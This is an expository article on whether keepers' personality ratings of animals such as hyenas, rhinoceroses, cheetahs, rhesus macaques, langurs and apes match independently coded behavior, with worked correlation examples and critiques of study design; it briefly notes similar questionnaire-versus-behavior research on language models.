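# Do personality ratings match behavior? Evidence from animals and language models

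## What it means for a trait rating to match behavior

Animals of the same species differ from one another in fairly lasting ways, which biologists and psychologists call animal personality. Researchers measure it mainly by asking people who know an animal to rate it on adjectives such as "bold" or "sociable", or by watching the animal and recording what it does. Suppose the keepers of a small zoo group rate a monkey called Rosa 7 out of 7 for "aggressive". Strangers who don't know the rating then watch the group for ten hours and count Rosa's bites and threats. If she bites and threatens more than her companions do, the rating is informative about her behavior, and someone could use it alone to predict a little of what she will do next week. Otherwise, the rating may reflect the keepers' ideas more than Rosa's habits.

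Observing behavior takes far more time than rating it. Uher and Visalberghi (2016), in *Observations versus assessments of personality*, recorded each fully tested capuchin monkey for about 31 hours over 60 days, while the people who rated the same monkeys filled in a 55-item questionnaire. If ratings match behavior well, a questionnaire can replace much of the watching. Researchers now ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, behave in tasks as their answers to a personality questionnaire would predict. Some report that they do not.

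### Ratings and codes

A trait rating is a judgment of how well an adjective or general description fits an individual, usually on a numbered scale. In *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, Uher and Asendorpf (2008) asked ten keepers at Leipzig Zoo to rate 20 apes on statements such as "[Animal's name] is very curious", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The keepers had worked with the apes for at least two and a half years.

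A behavior code is the count, duration or latency (the time before an act begins) of a defined act, which an observer records live or from video. The codes for curiosity in the same apes included how long an ape took to touch oddly colored food, how many pieces of that food it rejected and how long it handled a new object. The biologist Alison Bell described an even simpler method to Scienceline, a science news site. She divides a fish tank into a grid and records which squares each stickleback enters. She may call wide roaming "exploratory behavior", but she will not call a fish curious or brave.

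A behavior rating falls between a trait rating and a behavior code. An observer watches one session and then scores how the individual acted in it, for example 4 out of 5 for "nervous". The observer must decide which acts count as nervous and how to combine them, probably using the same everyday idea of a nervous animal that the owner or keeper used for the trait rating. If both believe that small dogs are nervous, both will rate small dogs higher, and their scores will correlate even if small dogs don't tremble more. Behavior codes, such as counts of trembles or seconds spent hiding, leave much less room for this bias. A correlation between trait ratings and behavior ratings is therefore weaker evidence that trait ratings match behavior than an equally large correlation between trait ratings and behavior codes.

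Researchers use these terms in different ways. Uher and Asendorpf use "behavior rating" to mean a keeper's general judgment about a described act, such as whether an ape often touches new objects at great length. The keepers made these judgments from memory, so under the definitions above, the judgments are trait ratings with more concrete wording.

Coding behavior also involves judgment, because someone has to decide what to count. In *PERSONALITY DATA*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, David Funder asks whether arguing with someone is a single behavior, and whether raising the left arm two inches is. Once researchers have decided, they can check how consistently different observers apply the definitions. In the ape study, a second person independently recorded a fifth of the sessions, and the average agreement with the main observer was 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

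Uher and Visalberghi distinguish ratings from codes more sharply. An observer can see a monkey bite, but cannot see at any one moment that it bites more than its companions and goes on doing so for months. A rater has to infer this from memory, and one who disapproves of aggression may overestimate how often it happens. They conclude that ratings cannot capture behavior, only the ideas that raters have formed about it. This goes too far if it means that ratings carry no information about behavior. An acquaintance can in principle draw on hundreds of acts in dozens of situations, as the W. W. Norton chapter points out for people, and a correlation can measure how much of that information the rating retains.

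### The correlation coefficient

Data on Rosa alone cannot show whether ratings match behavior. Fifteen bites and threats in ten hours is a lot only if the other monkeys made fewer, so researchers need ratings and counts for the whole group. The figures below are invented.

| Monkey | Rating for "aggressive" (1–7) | Bites and threats in 10 hours | Rating minus average | Count minus average | Product |
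|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 7 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Bruno | 3 | 3 | −1 | −5 | 5 |
| Coco | 3 | 8 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dario | 4 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Elsa | 5 | 4 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Rosa | 7 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 21 |

The correlation coefficient, written *r*, expresses how closely the ratings and the counts go together. The average rating is 4 and the average count is 8. A monkey that is above average on both, or below average on both, contributes a positive product. Elsa, whose keepers think her fairly aggressive although she seldom bites, contributes a negative one. The products add up to 24. Dividing by a term for the spread of the two measures puts the result on a standard scale; the squared differences from the average add up to 16 for the ratings and 100 for the counts:

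$$r = \frac{24}{\sqrt{16 \times 100}} = 0.60$$

The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, counts rise with ratings in a perfect straight line; at −1, counts fall in a perfect straight line as ratings rise; and at 0, there is no straight-line relation. The coefficient depends only on how the animals compare with one another, so if the keepers had rated every monkey one point lower, *r* would still be 0.60. Psychologists call this correlation "correspondence" when the ratings are trait ratings and other people have recorded the behavior independently.

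In a small group, one animal can change *r* a lot. Without Rosa, the correlation falls to −0.08 for the other five monkeys. Real samples of captive animals are often not much bigger. With 16 to 20 apes per comparison, Uher and Asendorpf could tell a correlation from chance only if it was above 0.47.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error, and it ranges from 0 to 1. One way to estimate it is to take the same measurement twice and correlate the results. In an example from OpenTextBC's *Psychological Measurement*, students filled in a self-esteem scale twice, a week apart, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.95. A correlation of 0.80 or more usually counts as good.

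### Three criteria of accuracy

The psychologists Samuel Gosling, Virginia Kwan and Oliver John used three criteria to test whether people judge the personalities of dogs as accurately as those of other people, and found that they do on all three. Internal consistency means that one judge's ratings of related traits agree. For example, a keeper who rates an animal high on "aggressive" should also rate it high on "quarrelsome" and low on "gentle". Consensus means that different judges of the same animal agree. Correspondence means that the judgments correlate with behavior that someone else recorded.

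Researchers can establish internal consistency and consensus from questionnaires alone. A keeper who had never looked at Rosa could still rate her consistently, and a team of keepers could agree because they shared a mistaken belief. Of the three criteria, only correspondence uses evidence other than the raters' judgments.

The raters in the capuchin study probably shared an error. At the research center in Italy where Uher and Visalberghi collected their behavior codes, 13 people rated the monkeys and agreed reasonably well. Their ratings differed between males and females on 12 of 20 traits, while the behavior codes differed on only two, aggressiveness toward other monkeys and dominance. The raters thought males were much less anxious than females, but in the tests the males were, if anything, slightly more anxious. Uher and Visalberghi attribute the extra differences to human stereotypes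 about the sexes, which the raters applied to the monkeys. The comparison covered only 11 males and 16 females, so the codes could easily have missed a real, moderate difference on any single trait. The small sample is a less convincing explanation for anxiety, impulsiveness and vigilance, where the codes leaned in the opposite direction from the ratings.

Raters may also choose the same rating, such as "often", but mean different things by it. Six of the raters wrote down how they understood each item. One item described a monkey that jumps at the grate when somebody stands in front of the cage and may try to grab them. Some raters thought this described an animal that feels threatened by people, while others thought it described a bold one.

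Keepers who work together also discuss their animals, so they may agree about an animal's reputation without having checked it themselves. In both primate studies, the researchers told raters not to compare notes, but that couldn't remove the influence of years of earlier conversation. Uher and Asendorpf did find a sign that their keepers' agreement came from watching the animals. The keepers agreed most about the traits they had the most opportunity to see at the research center (*r* = 0.63 for single adjectives in the first round), which would be odd if their agreement came mostly from gossip.

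### What makes a test of correspondence strong

Factors unrelated to the raters' accuracy can inflate the correlation between ratings and behavior, and much of the design of a good study goes into preventing this.

Different people should rate the animals and record their behavior. A keeper who already thinks Rosa is aggressive, and who also counts her threats, will be quicker to count a stare as a threat. Three of the 13 capuchin raters also recorded behavior for the study, which leaves a little room for this bias. The observers should also be blind, meaning that they don't know the trait ratings of the animals they watch. In the ape study, raters and observers didn't know each other's results, and the keepers stayed away from the recording sessions, except for a few who helped run two of the tests. Observers who don't know the ratings can still tell that a monkey is male or that a dog is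 a pit bull, so a stereotype about males or pit bulls can affect both the ratings and the behavior record. Precise behavior codes protect against this better than blinding does.

The rating and the recording should also come from separate occasions. If the keepers rate Rosa just after a fight, and the strangers' count comes from the same fight, the two will match but give little evidence of how Rosa usually behaves. Repeating the measurements helps. Uher and Asendorpf recorded the apes in two periods about two weeks apart, and the keepers rated them twice, about five weeks apart.

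Finally, researchers should decide in advance which behavior goes with which trait. The capuchin study had 20 traits and 146 behavior measures, which makes 2,920 possible correlations. Even if no trait were related to behavior, about 146 of these would be significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance, so a researcher who looked for matches afterward would find plenty. Uher and Visalberghi avoided this by deriving both the traits and their behaviors from 68 publications on capuchins before comparing ratings with behavior.

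A trait rating and a behavior can be poorly matched even when researchers pair them in advance. An exercise in W. W. Norton's *WRAPPING IT UP*, the summary of Funder's chapter, describes an experimenter who gives someone ten unsolvable math problems, times how long the person works before giving up, and calls the result a real, behavioral measure of persistence. That time does measure behavior, but it may depend on how soon the person sees that the problems are hopeless, or on a wish to please the experimenter. So if a rating of persistence fails to predict that time, the raters may have misjudged the person or the experimenter may have timed the wrong thing, and a low correlation alone cannot show which.

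### Four kinds of personality evidence

Psychologists who study people can use more than ratings and codes. The W. W. Norton chapter divides the evidence into four kinds, each strong where another is weak.

A self-report is what people say about themselves, typically on a questionnaire. Self-reports are easy to collect and give access to thoughts and intentions that nobody else can see, but people flatter themselves and overlook their most constant habits. An informant report comes from someone who knows the individual. Informants see daily conduct and can allow for its context, but each sees only part of the person's life and remembers dramatic episodes better than routine ones. Life outcomes are checkable facts, such as a person's health record or employment. They matter in their own right but have many causes besides personality. The fourth kind of data is behavior, recorded by directly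 observing what someone does. It is hard to collect, and its meaning is often uncertain, as the persistence example illustrates.

Three of the four are available for animals. The keepers' trait ratings are informant reports, and the strangers' counts are behavior. For life outcomes, the psychologist Alexander Weiss, in a handbook chapter from Guilford Press (2021), cites links between personality and high rank in Barbary macaques and barnacle geese, and between personality and whether dogs succeed in training as detector dogs. Animals cannot give self-reports, so every animal study of correspondence compares what the animal does with someone else's opinion of it.

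Most studies of language models start with a self-report, in which the model answers a questionnaire about itself. The questionnaire often covers the Big Five, the most widely used set of human personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Researchers then compare the scores with what the same model does in tasks. These studies have no equivalent of the keepers who rate an animal after watching it for years.

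## Hyenas and other captive mammals

Spotted hyenas live in clans led by a dominant female. Cubs inherit their mother's rank, and high-ranking females and their young eat first. In *Personality Dimensions in Spotted Hyenas (Crocuta crocuta)*, Gosling (1998) studied a captive colony of 20 females and 14 males at the University of California, Berkeley. He wanted to know whether people familiar with the hyenas could agree on how they differed, and whether these people saw differences other than rank.

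Gosling supports the use of ratings by citing an early attempt at the Yerkes primate laboratories to do without them. Staff there recorded the specific acts of chimpanzees for two years. They found that knowing a chimpanzee was "aggressive" helped them more before they entered a cage than reading a detailed record of what it had done.

### Four observers and 44 traits

Experts on hyenas cut a list of 60 candidate traits to 44. Three experts and three of the four people who would later rate the hyenas then defined each trait in terms of hyena behavior. "Aggressive" described a hyena that frequently directs displays, threats, chases and bites at other members of its group. "Persistent" described one that continues what it is doing while a higher-ranking hyena threatens it.

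The four raters had known the hyenas for 6.3 years on average. Each rated all 34 hyenas in a different random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic) to 5 (extremely characteristic). They based their ratings on the whole time they had known each hyena, and were told not to discuss the animals until the study was over.

The four raters agreed well on most traits. The reliability of their averaged ratings had a median of 0.71, and ranged from 0.90 for "aggressive" to 0.05 for "curious". Averaging makes ratings more reliable, so a reliability of 0.71 for four raters implies that any two of them correlated at only about 0.38. Gosling suspects that agreement was low on some traits because the hyenas hardly differed on them. Ratings of "careful", which had a reliability of 0.25, varied less than half as much between hyenas as ratings of "aggressive".

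In *Variation Among Free-Living Spotted Hyenas in Three Personality Traits*, Shaw (2012) objects that the raters worked together closely and had probably discussed the hyenas in detail before the study began. She adds that a few memorable incidents may have influenced their ratings.

Gosling then used principal components analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Five groups accounted for 77 percent of the variation: Assertiveness, Excitability, Human-Directed Agreeableness, Sociability and Curiosity. Because the study had more traits than hyenas, the grouping could easily come out differently in another colony, and Gosling calls it only the best current hypothesis. Curiosity looks the weakest of the five because the raters' reliability was low for the three traits that contribute most to it: "exploratory" (0.19), "impulsive" (0.37) and "curious" (0.05).

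### Dominance, sex, age and appearance

Gosling checked the ratings against each hyena's dominance, sex, age and appearance, mainly to rule out the possibility that all 44 trait ratings merely reflected one of these. He did not compare the ratings with behavior coded by blind observers.

Assertiveness correlated strongly (0.84) with an index of dominance, but the index was not independent of the raters, because two of its three parts were their own ratings of the same hyenas as "dominant" and "submissive". The definition of "dominant" included being "unhesitant" and able to threaten others, which is hard to tell apart from "confident" and "bold", two of the traits that make up Assertiveness. A rater who overestimates a hyena's confidence will probably overestimate her dominance too, and the two errors will raise the correlation.

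The third part was the hyena's rank in her group. Gosling doesn't report a separate correlation between rank and Assertiveness, but it was probably substantial, because the three parts of the index agreed closely (reliability 0.94). However, people who had worked with the colony for years must have known roughly how the hyenas ranked, and may have called a hyena assertive because she was at the top. The index is better evidence on the question Gosling was asking. It correlated with the other four dimensions at between −0.19 and 0.02, so the raters saw more than rank.

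Females scored higher than males on Assertiveness by 1.46 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals typically vary), which is a very large difference. On "bold", for example, females averaged 3.7 and males 2.4. This fits the field studies that Shaw cites, in which wild females attack more often and more fiercely than males. But the raters knew each hyena's sex and what to expect of the species, so a stereotype could have produced the same result, as one probably did with the capuchin monkeys. If so, the stereotype was narrow, since 32 of the 44 traits showed no significant sex difference.

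Neither age nor appearance correlated significantly with any of the five dimensions. But the same raters also scored appearance, and they tended to rate better-looking hyenas as less excitable. With 34 animals, that correlation (−0.34) is just short of significance.

Gosling left it to future researchers to test whether ratings like these "converge with objective indexes of behavior". No later study appears to have tested this for hyenas.

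### Free-living hyenas

Research on wild hyenas has instead used behavior without ratings. Shaw analyzed records that Mara Hyena Project observers collected on one clan in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve between 1988 and 2009. She measured boldness by how close each hyena came to lions, compared with the other hyenas present. Lions kill many hyenas, but approaching them also gives hyenas a chance to steal food.

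Females differed consistently in boldness, but males did not. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in boldness. Hyenas also came closer when there was food or when they outnumbered the lions more heavily, and stayed farther away from male lions. If Gosling's "bold" ratings had been tested against how close a hyena came in a single encounter, the correlation would have been at most about 0.26 (the square root of 0.07), even if the ratings had captured each hyena's lasting boldness perfectly.

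From one session to the next, hyenas were consistent in how intensely they attacked but not in how often, although their lifetime averages differed clearly. Those that attacked fiercely over food were not necessarily fierce in other situations. Gosling's raters had to give each hyena a single score for "aggressive", so how well that score matched behavior would depend a good deal on which kind of aggression an observer counted.

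Boldness may depend just as much on the setting. *Responses of spotted hyenas to lions reflect individual differences in behavior* (Watts, Blankenship and colleagues, 2010) reports that when wild hyenas heard recordings of lion roars, those that took more risks were also more vigilant. Shaw notes that these differences appeared only around lions, not at dens.

### Black rhinoceroses

Researchers have directly compared keepers' ratings with recorded behavior in other zoo mammals. Carlstead, Mellen and Kleiman (1999), in *Black Rhinoceros (Diceros bicornis) in U.S. Zoos*, had keepers at 19 zoos rate 60 rhinoceroses, mostly on how often they had seen each animal do things such as spray urine or chase another rhinoceros. The researchers kept 14 of the 52 items, mainly those on which keepers differed least, and combined most of them into six traits.

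Trained researchers then filmed 53 of the rhinoceroses in a standard test. Each rhinoceros spent 15 minutes in a slightly unusual situation, such as another animal's enclosure, before a keeper brought in a traffic cone. Twenty minutes later, the keeper brought in a brick wrapped in a paper towel with the urine of an unfamiliar female on it. One person scored all the videotapes on eight measures of behavior, including how soon the rhinoceros touched each object. Carlstead and colleagues do not mention whether this person knew the keepers' ratings.

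Pairing six traits with eight codes gives 48 correlations, of which 12 were significant. Chance alone would produce two or three. The 12 ranged from 0.26 to 0.39 in absolute value, and the three lowest fall slightly short of the usual significance threshold for 53 animals. The table shows some pairs one might expect to match.

| Keeper's rating | Behavior in the test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
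| Olfactory behaviors (sniffing, urine spraying) | How often it sniffed the ground | 0.39 |
| Fear | Time before touching the scented towel | 0.35 |
| Fear | Time before touching the cone | 0.13 |
| Patrolling | Time spent moving about | 0.26 |
| Chasing, repetitive movement and mouthing | How often it charged the towel, snorting | 0.09 |

Rhinoceroses with high fear ratings were slower to touch the towel, but hardly slower to touch the cone. The rating for chasing more clearly failed to match behavior. The questionnaire described this item as chasing or charging other rhinoceroses with a snorting sound, but the score that included it was almost unrelated to snorting charges at the towel. Rhinoceroses with higher scores tended to touch the towel sooner (−0.32), which Carlstead and colleagues found difficult to interpret.

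Rhinoceroses rated higher on "friendly to keeper" touched the cone sooner (−0.36) and spent longer with it (0.37). They may be bolder with new things, or they may only have been more willing to approach something that came from a keeper, since a keeper had just brought the cone in.

Two features of the design probably weakened the correlations. Only one keeper rated each rhinoceros, so the scores could not be averaged across keepers. Different keepers also rated different animals, and a keeper who gives every animal high scores makes a whole zoo look unusual. On the other hand, Carlstead and colleagues did not predict beforehand which traits would match which behaviors, so a few of the 12 matches are probably due to chance.

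They also report good agreement among keepers, but they measured it in a way that favors high scores. For the 21 rhinoceroses with at least three raters, agreement on how to order the 14 items for a single animal averaged 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most keepers will put "allows touching" above "mouthing" because most zoo rhinoceroses let keepers touch them and few do much mouthing. Keepers could agree on that and still disagree about which of two animals is more fearful.

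In a second survey two years later, ratings of 44 rhinoceroses correlated with the first set at 0.58 for "dominant" and 0.34 for "fearful", but at 0.00 for chasing. Animals may have had new companions by then, which could change how often they chased.

The researchers also looked at a life outcome, breeding success, measured as a rhinoceros's number of births per year spent with a partner. In 29 pairs, the more dominant the keepers rated the female relative to the male, the better the pair bred (*r* = 0.75). However, keepers generally know which of their animals have bred, which may have influenced their ratings. The second survey replicated only some of the breeding results. Males rated high for dominance again bred less, but the strongest correlation for males in the first survey, between breeding and olfactory behaviors, went from −0.65 to 0.09.

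### Cheetahs, leopards and deer

*Behavioral differences as predictors of breeding status in captive cheetahs* (Wielebnowski, 1999) compared observers' and keepers' ratings of 44 cheetahs with how the animals reacted to a mirror. According to Carlstead and colleagues, cheetahs rated high for "active", "aggressive" and "excitable" approached the mirror more often and growled and hissed at it more, while those rated high for fear took longer to approach. Neither Wielebnowski's abstract nor Carlstead and colleagues' summary of her results mentions blinding.

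Carter, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating animal personalities*, count 22 significant correlations out of 75 in Wielebnowski's cheetah study, where chance would produce about four. They report correlations of 0.26 to 0.39 for the cheetahs and 0.25 to 0.62 for the rhinoceroses. But the rhinoceros study itself reports 0.26 to 0.39, so they probably swapped the two ranges, which would make the strongest cheetah correlation 0.62.

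Razal, Pisacane and Miller (2016), in *Multifaceted Approach to Personality Assessment in Cheetahs (Acinonyx jubatus)*, studied fewer animals but observed them far more. Four trained volunteers watched each of 17 cheetahs at the San Diego Zoo Safari Park twice a day, five days a week, for three months. Four keepers received the questionnaire only after the last observation, so the volunteers could not have known the ratings while recording behavior.

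But Razal and colleagues made little use of this advantage in their analysis. They put the ratings, five recorded behaviors and a stress hormone into one principal components analysis, then compared the resulting components with four other measures of behavior, including pacing and grooming. If a component already includes recorded behavior, its correlation with other behavior is not an independent test of the keepers' ratings. For example, the Interactive component correlated at 0.64 with the variety of the cheetahs' behavior, but it consisted mostly of recorded exploration and friendly contact. The Insecure component came almost entirely from keepers' ratings, and it did not correlate significantly with any of the four measures.

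Razal and colleagues don't report how each rating correlated with its matching behavior, but one can estimate this by multiplying the two measures' contributions to each component and adding up the products. On this estimate, ratings for aggression toward other cheetahs correlated with recorded aggression at about 0.67, "playful" with recorded play at about 0.41, and "curious" with exploring enrichment objects at about 0.32. With 17 animals, only the first correlation is clearly more than chance. Housing may partly explain even that one, because six of the cheetahs lived alone and had little opportunity to fight, and keepers had less opportunity to see how they treated others.

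Some of the highest correlations come from other captive mammals. *Behavioral reactions relate to adrenal activity and temperament in male clouded leopards* reports that the cats keepers rated as anxious hid in their nest boxes more often before the tests began (*r* = 0.80) and lay down less (*r* = −0.52). Carter and colleagues also list a study of 15 fallow deer in which ratings of boldness correlated at 0.79 with an experimental test. A sample of 15 can easily exaggerate a correlation, because only a large correlation will reach significance.

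Tetley and O'Hara (2012), in *Ratings of animal personality as a tool for improving the breeding, management*, reviewed zoo studies published since 1995 and concluded that keepers' ratings are reliable, valid and related to behavior. The rhinoceros and cheetah studies support a relation to behavior, since both found several times as many significant correlations as chance would produce. But most of the pairings they tested showed no significant correlation, including 36 of 48 for the rhinoceroses and 53 of 75 for Wielebnowski's cheetahs. Some of those pairings were unlikely to match in the first place. For example, there is no obvious reason why a rhinoceros that is friendly to its keeper should urinate more often during a test.

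## Monkeys and apes

### Rhesus monkeys

Several questionnaires for rating primates go back to the psychologist Joan Stevenson-Hinde, who studied rhesus monkeys. In 1978 she and Marion Zunz published a list of adjectives that experts on the species had nominated. Ratings on these adjectives formed three groups, which they called confident, excitable and sociable. Uher and Asendorpf point out that other researchers found the same three groups in two more macaque species and in chimpanzees. But chimpanzee ratings on a list adapted from a human questionnaire repeatedly formed six groups. The groups therefore depend partly on the adjectives used, and "confident" may cover different traits in different studies.

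Stevenson-Hinde and two colleagues (1980) later rated rhesus monkeys repeatedly and recorded their behavior. Konečná and colleagues (2012), in *Personality in Barbary macaques (Macaca sylvanus)*, cite this work as evidence that such ratings are stable over time and predict behavior.

Capitanio (1999), in *Personality Dimensions in Adult Male Rhesus Macaques*, wanted to know whether ratings would still predict behavior years later and in different surroundings. He started with ratings of adult males that lived in half-acre cages, and found four dimensions: Sociability, Confidence, Excitability and Equability (roughly, an even temper). He then compared the males' scores with their behavior in several other settings:

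- the groups they were born into
- individual cages, where researchers tested their reactions
- small social groups, some stable and some unstable
- sessions in which they watched videotapes
- stable pairs

Some of these observations came up to 4.5 years after the ratings. Males high in Sociability had more friendly interactions. Confident males were more aggressive, and other monkeys seemed to find them less attractive company. Males high in Equability were more passive and less aggressive. Excitable males behaved somewhat inconsistently toward others, which Capitanio thinks may reflect an overreaction to new circumstances they could not escape.

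The study's main strengths are the long delay and the change of setting, because a fight that influenced the raters' opinion of a male could not also have been part of the behavior recorded years later in another group. Capitanio calls the predictability substantial, but Uher and Asendorpf describe the correlations in this and two similar primate studies as low to moderate. They also call these studies exploratory, because each compared a few rated dimensions with many single behaviors, which makes chance matches more likely.

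Sociability was also strongly related to how many relatives a male had in the group he was born into. Capitanio takes this as a sign that upbringing shapes the trait. It could also mean that a male with many relatives looks sociable whatever his temperament, because he has more partners to sit with and groom. That would help explain friendly behavior in the group he was born into, but not in later groups or pairs without his relatives.

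### Hanuman langurs

In *Personality in Free-Ranging Hanuman Langur (Semnopithecus entellus) Males*, Konečná, Lhota and colleagues (2008) studied a free-ranging band of 27 male langurs at a Hindu temple complex in Rajasthan, India, where people regularly fed them. Over five months, four students watched the males in half-hour sessions for a total of 341 hours, or about 12.5 hours per male. The same students then rated the males on 51 traits, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

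The students were therefore not blind to the males' behavior when they rated personality. By the time they rated a male as "dominant", they had spent months recording whom he drove away. Konečná and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of these observations by telling the students to rate their overall impressions and not to estimate how often a male did something. They also removed from the questionnaire's definitions any term that the students had used in coding behavior. But the students could still draw on their memories of what they had recorded.

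The reliability of the four students' averaged ratings was 0.58 for a typical trait. It was 0.93 for "dominant", but the students did not agree at all about which males were "persistent". The ratings formed three dimensions, Agreeableness, Confidence and Extraversion, which the researchers compared with 36 measures of behavior. With 27 males, a correlation had to exceed 0.38 to be significant. Of the 108 correlations, 18 were significant, compared with about five expected by chance.

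| Rated dimension | Recorded behavior | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Grunts and grimaces | 0.75 |
| Confidence | Displacing other males more than being displaced | 0.57 |
| Confidence | Aggression | 0.35 (not significant) |
| Agreeableness | Aggression | −0.44 |
| Agreeableness | Time spent grooming | 0.41 |
| Extraversion | Time spent resting | −0.44 |
| Extraversion | Time spent grooming | 0.38 (not significant) |

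The strongest result was a correlation of 0.82 between Confidence and a male's rank, which the researchers worked out from who displaced whom. Sex stereotypes cannot explain this correlation because all the langurs were male, and age is unlikely to explain much of it because 24 of the 27 were adults. A more serious problem is that the students who rated the langurs had also recorded the displacements, so they may have rated a male as confident because they knew he ranked high.

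The choice of measures may also have helped. In a pilot study, simple rates of behavior did not form anything like personality dimensions, so Konečná and colleagues constructed more complex measures, such as the ratio of approaches a male made to approaches he received. They chose some of these measures to parallel questionnaire items.

But extraverted males did not spend significantly more time near others, even though "sociable" was among the traits that contributed most to Extraversion and the questionnaire defined it as seeking company and spending a lot of time in it. If the students had simply turned their records into ratings, this correlation should have been high.

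### Chimpanzees

Recording the behavior first is an easy way to keep observers from knowing the ratings. In *Developing a comprehensive and comparative questionnaire for measuring personality in chimpanzees* (Freeman et al., 2013), 17 staff members rated 99 chimpanzees at a research center in Texas on 41 traits. For 60 of these animals, the study used behavior that three other people had recorded two years earlier for a different project. Those observers had watched each group for 41 hours on average and rated none of the chimpanzees.

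The ratings formed six dimensions, which Freeman and colleagues compared with 18 kinds of behavior. They report all 108 correlations and mark 20 as significant.

| Rated dimension | Recorded behavior | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Play | 0.52 |
| Extraversion | Time near others | −0.10 |
| Extraversion | Grooming others | −0.23 |
| Dominance | Displays | 0.43 |
| Dominance | Submissive acts | −0.28 |
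| Dominance | Fear grimaces | 0.00 |
| Agreeableness | Affiliation (friendly acts) | 0.34 |
| Reactivity | Aggression without contact | 0.09 |
| Methodical | Grooming oneself | −0.12 |

Freeman and colleagues count Reactivity among the dimensions that worked best. It includes the ratings for "irritable", "bullying" and "aggressive", so reactive chimpanzees should have attacked and threatened more. But Reactivity correlated at only 0.23 with aggression that involved contact, 0.09 with other aggression and 0.21 with displays, none of them significant. It did correlate at 0.35 with a combined score that included all three plus sexual behavior and other acts.

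The result for Extraversion resembles the one for langurs. Ratings of "solitary" and "depressed" lowered the score most, and ratings of "active" and "playful" raised it most. Chimpanzees rated as more extraverted did play more, but they spent no more time near others and, if anything, groomed them less. Age could explain much of the link with play, since the chimpanzees were between 8 and 48 years old and young ones play more. The correlations do not control for age, so raters who knew little more than each animal's age might have produced a good part of the 0.52 correlation. Sex may similarly explain some of the link between Dominance and displays, since male chimpanzees display more than females.

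Some of the correlations may be low because the behavior codes were unreliable. The observers rarely saw fear grimaces or food sharing, for example, and how often a chimpanzee did these things in one year did not predict the next year well. Raters have more experience to draw on, and the staff at the Texas center had worked with the chimpanzees for between six months and 21 years. *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees* cites earlier research in which ratings of chimpanzees were more reliable than behavior codes.

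Earlier chimpanzee studies found clearer links with social behavior. Konečná and colleagues report that in a study of zoo chimpanzees by Pederson, King and Landau (2005), ratings of Dominance correlated with aggressive and submissive behavior, and ratings of Extraversion with friendly behavior and attention to the public. Freeman and colleagues report that Vazire and colleagues (2007) found extraverted chimpanzees to be friendlier and less aggressive. But in the Texas study, extraverted chimpanzees took part in more contact aggression (0.37). Freeman and colleagues suggest that sociable chimpanzees may get into more fights because they interact more in every way. They also warn that contact aggression was too rare to measure well.

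### Adjectives and descriptions of behavior

When a rating doesn't match behavior, the rater may have missed the behavior, or may have noticed it but used the adjective to mean something else. Uher and Asendorpf's study of 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo can separate these explanations. Four or five keepers rated each ape on 17 adjectives, one per trait, and on 34 descriptions of behavior, usually two per trait. The descriptions contained only verbs and a situation. One description for curiosity, scored in reverse, was that the ape mostly ignores unfamiliar food.

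Observers separately coded the apes' behavior in 14 tests and two everyday situations, from more than 120 hours of video and 240 hours of live observation. In the persistence test, an ape that had learned to get rewards by pressing buttons found that 20 buttons no longer produced any. In the dominance test, two apes in neighboring cages could both reach for one piece of banana in a transparent tunnel. To test anxiety and several other traits, a masked experimenter silently offered food and poked a glove's stiffened fingers through the mesh.

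The adjectives had an average correlation of 0.35 with the behavior codes, and the descriptions had one of 0.56. Seven of the 17 adjectives correlated significantly with the matching codes, compared with 13 of the 17 sets of descriptions. The table shows ten of the traits.

| Trait | Adjective and codes | Description and codes | Adjective and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness to youngsters | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
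| Dominance | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Physical activity | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Curiosity | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Persistence | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Aggressiveness to humans | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Anxiousness | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Friendliness to humans | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Friendliness to other apes | −0.06 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Vigilance | −0.15 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Friendliness to other apes shows the difference most clearly. Keepers' ratings of how often apes groomed others or sat in contact with them correlated at 0.63 with the codes, so they knew which apes did these things often. But those were not the apes they called friendly. They must have meant something else by the word, perhaps tolerance or a lack of quarrels. Defining it with more adjectives may not solve the problem. Stevenson-Hinde's list defines "gentle" as responding to others "in an easy, kind manner", and raters could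 understand "kind" in as many ways as "friendly".

The comparison favored the descriptions, however. Uher and Asendorpf wrote them to match behavior they also planned to code, so a keeper who answered accurately was almost bound to agree with the codes. Most traits also had two descriptions but only one adjective, and an average of two items usually contains less random error. The adjectives may also refer to a wider range of behavior than the tests covered, as Uher and Asendorpf acknowledge. An ape's keepers might call it anxious because of how it behaves when the group quarrels, which the anxiety tests did not measure. So the gap between 0.56 and 0.35 shows that descriptions better predict the acts they describe, but not that they would better predict other behavior.

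The study included only five apes of each species, and its correlations pool all four species. Pooling could inflate some of the correlations. If chimpanzees are more active than gorillas and the keepers know it, ratings of activity will correlate with recorded activity even if the keepers cannot tell an active chimpanzee from a lazy one.

Uher and Asendorpf also tried to find out how the keepers chose adjectives. For six traits, the codes did not improve predictions of the adjective ratings once the descriptions had been taken into account. Uher and Asendorpf infer that keepers recall how often an ape does particular things and choose the adjective accordingly. But the same keepers rated both the adjectives and the descriptions in the same session. If a keeper wrongly thought an ape greedy, the mistake would affect both ratings and make them agree with each other more than with the codes,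 however the keeper had formed the judgment.

### What averaging did to the ape correlations

Uher, Asendorpf and Call (2008), who describe the behavioral tests on the same apes, argue that behavior fluctuates so much that researchers need to combine many observations, and that these must be consistent enough to combine. The researchers in the rating study followed this advice by repeating most tests four to six times, putting all the measures on a common scale, and averaging them into one score per trait before comparing the scores with ratings.

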